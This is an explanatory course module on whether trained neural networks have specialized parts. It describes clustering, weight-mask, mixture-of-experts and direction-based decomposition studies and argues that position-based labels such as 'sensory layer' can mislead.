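| How the task depends on A and B | Remove A alone | Damage both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Task survives | Task recovers |
| Both are necessary | Task fails | Task still fails |

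Removing only A would miss its role when B can take over, while restoring only A would miss it when the task needs both. If removing the 20 heads had little effect but restoring them brought back the meanings of split words, the model would probably have a backup for them. The next step would be to find the backup and remove it together with the heads.

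## Module: testing whether trained networks have specialized parts

An ablation study tests a part that a researcher has already picked out. Whether the whole network divides into such parts, or modules, is a separate question. The term "module" can mean two things.

Structural modularity is the extent to which a network's units form groups with dense or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. Functional modularity is the extent to which different parts of the network do different jobs and damage to one part leaves the other jobs intact. A firm whose staff sit in two separate buildings but all do a bit of everything has only structural modularity, while a firm whose accountants and designers share one open office has only functional modularity.

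Functional specialization is a matter of degree. A unit that matters four times as much for grammar as for arithmetic is specialized for grammar, but it isn't a grammar module, because removing it would still hurt arithmetic.

"Sensory", "integrative" and "motor" describe functions, so these words require functional modularity. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) takes four requirements for a module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind. A module should carry out only part of the overall task, respond only to certain kinds of input, and have little access to information outside itself, and damage to it should not affect the other modules. The early layers of a text-only language model fail the damage requirement, because a model that can't process its input fails at everything. Most layers also fail the limited-access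 requirement, because they can read whatever earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in networks that classify images. They drew each network as a graph, with a point for every neuron and a line for every connection, and gave each line the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the points into 12 groups, looking for a division with a low normalized cut:

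n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(X₁₂, rest) / vol(X₁₂)

W(X, rest) is the total weight of the lines that leave group X, and vol(X) adds up the weights of all the lines at each neuron in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. For twelve completely separate groups, the total would be 0. If the connections were unrelated to the groups, and the groups were equally large, each would send 11/12 of its weight outside and the total would be 11.

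Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and training usually lowered them. Any unevenness in the weights can lower the n-cut, so the researchers also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, 50 times per network, and clustered the shuffled copies. This is a stricter control than a network with fresh random weights, because each copy has the same weights as the trained network in different places.

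The results depended on how the researchers trained the networks. Many networks trained with dropout, pruning (deleting up to 90 percent of the connections) or both were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Six large networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were also more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies. But a mid-sized network trained on small pictures without pruning was no more clusterable than it had been before training. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report of this work, describes even the clusterable networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

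Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage modules through the task, by squeezing two handwritten digits side by side into one picture. In some data sets the digits were unrelated and the right answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could benefit from processing each half separately. In others, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on unrelated digits differed more from their shuffled copies, though their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on matching digits.

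Some of the same researchers then asked whether the clusters do separable jobs. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) deleted the neurons of one cluster in one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were very important. The average cluster was more important than a random set in one ImageNet network, but less important in a network trained on small pictures.

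If a cluster had the job of recognizing trucks, deleting it should hurt the network's recognition of trucks much more than its recognition of cats. This almost never happened. In most networks, deleting a cluster even spread the damage more evenly over the categories than deleting a random set of neurons did. A single artificial picture could excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random set, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features. But the method finds groups that matter without identifying what they do, and using a label like "sensory" requires knowing what a group does.

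### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the job and looked for the weights that do it. They trained a network, froze its weights and gave every weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ, which is either 0 or 1:

weight in use = wᵢ × bᵢ

They then trained only the switches, on a single sub-task, to minimize

error on the sub-task + α × (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N)

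The score lᵢ determines how likely switch i is to be on. The penalty turns off weights that the sub-task doesn't need, and the weights that stay on are the module for that sub-task. The switches are all-or-nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing one the network already had.

They wanted to know whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when the same function comes up again.

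To test whether networks use different weights for different operations, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. When only the addition weights were left, a feedforward network given a multiplication problem tended to add the numbers instead.

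The networks therefore showed some specialization, but the overlap figures exaggerate it because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the shared weights would be only 26 percent (1/3.8) of the weights in use.

The test for reuse required a network to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One set of weights could do both because the operation is the same. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would score 1 percent.

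| Weights left in the network | a + b, feedforward | c + d, feedforward | a + b, recurrent | c + d, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were.

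Csordás and colleagues think routing is what keeps the network from using one adder for both sums. The network would have to carry c and d to the place where a and b arrive, in the same format, and then carry their sum to the other output. A standard network can move a number only through weights, which also transform it, so learning a second adder seems easier than learning to deliver numbers unchanged.

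Anderson proposed the opposite for the brain, where new abilities reuse old parts. Transformers may reuse parts more, because attention heads can move information around. Claude, for example, seemed to use one stored country to answer questions about the capital, the language and the continent. But attention doesn't guarantee reuse. Csordás and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate commands like "jump twice" into actions, then trained a mask on some of the commands. The masked model did badly on new combinations that followed the same rules, although the full model could handle them. The full model had evidently learned some combinations separately.

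Masking also revealed specialization that clustering had missed. In image classifiers, some weights served a single category. When the weights for airplanes were removed, the network misclassified many airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, however, found almost no clusters specific to one category. Both results can be true if a category's weights are scattered across neurons that also serve other functions, because a search for tightly connected groups would miss those weights.

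### Two networks and the link between them

One can test how far structure produces function by building the structure into a network and varying it. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two recurrent networks of 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The combined network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. Each half needed only one bit from the other, so the task is close to ideal for specialization.

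Of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the halves, the researchers allowed a fraction p. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, then works out as

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

With two equal halves, Q runs from 0 to 0.5. To measure specialization, they scored how strongly a half was tied to its own digit and to the other half's digit:

specialization = (own − other) / (own + other)

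If one could read a half's own digit from it 90 percent of the time and the other digit 10 percent of the time, that half would score 0.8. If one could read the other digit 80 percent of the time instead, the half would score only 0.06.

They obtained the scores in three ways: reading a digit from the half's output, counting how many of the weights in a learned mask lay in that half, and checking how similar the half's activity stayed when only one digit changed. A readout from all 100 neurons worked very well even when the recurrent weights were random, so the researchers read from a bottleneck of five neurons instead. A mask can also produce a working network from random weights, so they checked that masks did substantially better on trained ones.

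| Fraction of connections between the halves (p) | Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | The mask score starts to rise substantially |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | The other two scores start to rise |

With 18 percent of the possible connections, a network can look clearly modular on a wiring diagram even though its two halves do much the same work. A map of connections, in a brain or a network, therefore does not prove that the parts have separate jobs. Transformer layers are much less separate than these halves, since they all share the residual stream.

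The version published in 2025 used smaller modules and added some conditions. When both modules received both digits, they specialized only once they were so small that neither could recognize both digits alone. They specialized less when the two digits tended to be equal, because each digit then helped predict the other. A large language model has far more units than these networks but also far more to learn, so it is hard to say whether it falls above or below that size threshold.

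Specialization also changed while the network was running. When modules had many connections between them, their specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If the input was noisy, it kept falling, because each time step brought new information worth sharing. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize on it. Béna and Goodman conclude that a fixed notion of specialization is probably too simple. This suggests that a functional label for a part may stop being accurate within a few time steps.

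### Experts in language models

Many recent language models contain parts that engineers did separate on purpose. In a mixture-of-experts model, each of many layers has a set of MLPs, called experts, in place of a single one. A small router scores them for every token and sends the token to the best few:

output = g₁ E₁(h) + g₂ E₂(h) + …

E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their weights. The name "expert" suggests a specialist in biology and another in law.

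In 2024, Albert Jiang and others looked for such specialists in Mixtral, which sends each token to two of the eight experts in each layer. Mixtral used the experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy texts and research papers from other fields. The clearest patterns concerned the form of the text. For example, Mixtral often sent the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

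More recent work has found divisions that depend on depth. In 2025, Lucas Bandarkar and others gave several mixture-of-experts models the same texts in many languages. In the early and late layers, the choice of experts depended on the language, while in the middle layers it was much more similar across languages. They then pushed the routers toward middle-layer experts that were often used for a task in English, and scores in other languages rose by 1 or 2 percent. This is some causal evidence that languages share the middle layers, while the early and late layers deal with particular languages. The evidence comes from experts, which the network already keeps separate.

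But an expert can be essential without being a specialist. In 2025, Zunhai Su and others removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model began to repeat itself and produce uninformative text. As with the "language units" of Gemma-2B, the removal impaired everything at once, so it doesn't show that these experts have a specific function.

### Specialization that nobody built in

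Some networks develop specialized parts without any built-in division. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognize objects were poor at recognizing faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide reports less separation for food and cars, which don't seem to have specialized areas in the human brain either.

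Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News (*An optimized solution for face recognition*) that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The networks show that a face system can arise without anyone designing it, but the idea that the brain's system arose for the same reason is still a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges.

The poor transfer between faces and objects is better evidence for this case than units that respond to faces, because it shows that the two tasks benefit from different features. Face-responsive units alone would not be enough, since Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found them in an image network whose weights they had randomly shuffled.

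Labels based on depth also fail to capture this division. The early stages were general and the final stages had separate components for faces, so the two systems lie side by side in the late layers. Calling those layers "motor" or "integrative" gives both systems the same name.

Training on many tasks can have a similar effect. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and others trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, many of them borrowed from experiments on monkeys. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a signal, and another was to report which of two signals was stronger. To compare how much a unit took part in tasks A and B, they measured how much its activity varied across the trials of each:

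(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A score of 1 means that the unit's activity varies only in task A, and −1 means only in task B. In one network, the units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks. Two tasks required the network to attend to one of two inputs and ignore the other. Switching off one group of units ruined performance on the first of these tasks but not the second, and switching off another group did the reverse. A third group was necessary for both.

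Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity. More than 80 percent of networks with softplus or ReLU, which have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or a non-negative version of it had two, the fewest the method could return. Yang's team could not explain why the activation function had this effect.

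When the networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protected earlier learning, more of their units took part equally in two tasks. Recordings from monkeys resembled these mixed networks more than the sharply clustered ones.

### Modules made of directions

A tanh network may still be modular in a way that a search through its units can't reveal. Suppose that task A depends on a number a, task B on a number b, and two units hold

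h = (a + b, a − b)

Both units take part in both tasks, and switching off either one leaves a mixture from which neither number can be recovered. But half the sum of the units is a, and half their difference is b. Setting the difference to zero while keeping the sum fixed changes the units to (a, a), which removes b and leaves a intact. The two tasks therefore have separate modules, which are directions in activation space rather than individual units.

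Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such modules in trained networks. They looked for a matrix Q (unrelated to the measure Q above) that turns a layer's activity h into three blocks of coordinates:

Q h = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

One block is for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. Q could be one of three kinds of matrix. A permutation only sorts the units into groups, so it finds modules made of units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes, as in the example above. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and slant them, which is necessary if the directions for A and B aren't at right angles.

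For recurrent networks, the researchers trained Q so that a simple readout could perform task A from z_A alone and task B from z_B alone. A successful readout doesn't show that the network uses those blocks, so they tested Q by ablation on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they converted the activity with Q, set one block to zero, converted the result back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue.

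One set of ten networks saw noisy motion and noisy colour together and had to report whichever one a signal indicated. With an invertible Q, the average accuracy was:

| What the researchers removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| The rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. To summarize such results, Saha and colleagues calculate an index by subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended drops, counting negative results as zero. Accuracy drops by 36.4 points on the motion task for the motion block and by 31.4 points on the colour task for the colour block. The larger unintended drop is 3.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Permutations and rotations gave values near zero on these networks.

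The separation is partial, as the last row of the table shows. Removing the rest of the activity lowered performance on each task by about 15 points, so the two tasks also depend on something they share.

The same networks give a clear example of information that has no causal role. The researchers found one direction for motion and another for colour, each explaining about three quarters of the variance in the strength of its signal. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

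They then returned to networks like Yang's, trained on 11 of the tasks, and compared the opposite-direction task with the stronger-signal task:

| Kind of decomposition | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A better search for groups of units raised the tanh result only to 0.08. The tanh network has no modules for these tasks if modules must be groups of units, but it has fairly distinct ones if the axes can be rotated.

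The controls make it unlikely that a matrix this flexible created a separation where none exists. For each of the motion and colour networks, the researchers tried 100 random matrices that stretched the activity as much as the learned one, and the average index was 0.0009. Matrices trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for those trained on the real answers. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation also showed little separation, with an index of at most about 0.05 under the best settings. The comparison between kinds of decomposition is somewhat less fair, because the researchers started the flexible searches from the results of the stricter ones and kept the best version found along the way.

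### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues tried to separate content from style in vision models. They redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles. They then trained Q so that versions of the same scene had similar content blocks, and different scenes in the same style had similar style blocks. For each new picture, they looked up the 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

In the transformer Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared the picture's content five times as often as those in the style block. When Q was restricted to sorting units into groups, both ratios were close to 1. Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not separate style well.

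The team used the same approach to separate grammar from meaning in three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL, sorting the units failed completely, but an invertible matrix separated grammar from meaning well. The "grammar" block may partly track small words such as "through" and "when", which sentences built on the same template often share, although the researchers found few identical words in identical positions.

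Saha and colleagues describe the vision and language results in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but they ablated only the recurrent networks. For pictures and sentences, they looked up neighbours, which tests a content claim. This method shows that the layer holds the two kinds of information in separable form, but not whether removing the grammar block would make the model lose its grammar and keep its grasp of meaning. The researchers name behavioral tests as the next step.

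This gap matters more because some of the matrices stretched the activity very unevenly. In certain settings, Q magnified one direction about 10,000 times more than another, so a difference too small to affect the rest of the network could dominate the search for neighbours. However, much milder matrices also gave good separation.

Researchers also have to specify which two functions to look for, and the method's results depend on settings such as the size of each block. They can use it to test a proposed division of work within a network, but not to discover one that nobody has thought of.

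### What a label would have to name

A brain region is a patch of tissue, so a stroke or a surgeon can remove it and leave the neighbouring patch intact. A module made of directions may instead be spread across every unit in a layer, along with all the other modules there, so that removing any group of units damages several modules at once. In that case, "sensory layer" and "motor layer" are misleading because they assign a function to a group of units rather than to directions.

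For the residual stream, there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Take a rotation R and turn every stream vector h into Rh. Replace each matrix A that reads from the stream with A Rᵀ, and each matrix B that writes to it with R B. Since Rᵀ R is the identity,

A Rᵀ (R h) = A h

so every layer reads exactly what it read before. Rotation doesn't change the root mean square of the entries either, so in models that normalize by it the final scores stay the same, once the scaling constants are folded into the matrices. Two models can therefore do the same calculation for every input while storing it in completely different entries of the stream. A claim that certain entries are the model's "language network" is about one way of writing the calculation down.

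The argument doesn't extend to MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating them would change the result. That may be why Han's team could find largely separate groups of neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning. A language model can have modules made of units, but researchers have to look for them where rotating the units would change the result.

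Depth can still matter if modules are directions. The J-space is a set of directions, and in Claude it holds its distinctive content only between certain layers. But depth alone is often a poor guide. In GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues could separate grammar from meaning at every depth they examined, so neither was confined to a particular band of layers.

Their comparison with brain scans is an even bigger problem for labels based on position. Both blocks came from the next-to-last layer of vision models. The style block better predicted activity in the early visual areas V1 and V2, while the content block better predicted activity in higher areas that respond to objects. If "sensory" means resembling early visual cortex, the best candidate here is the style block, a set of directions inside a layer that would be labeled "motor" by its position.

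Fedorenko and others reported in 2020 that, comparing individual voxels, they found no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning anywhere in the brain's language areas. Saha and colleagues point out that the two might still be separate as patterns across voxels. In that case, terms for regions would be too coarse even for the brain, at least for functions as closely related as these.
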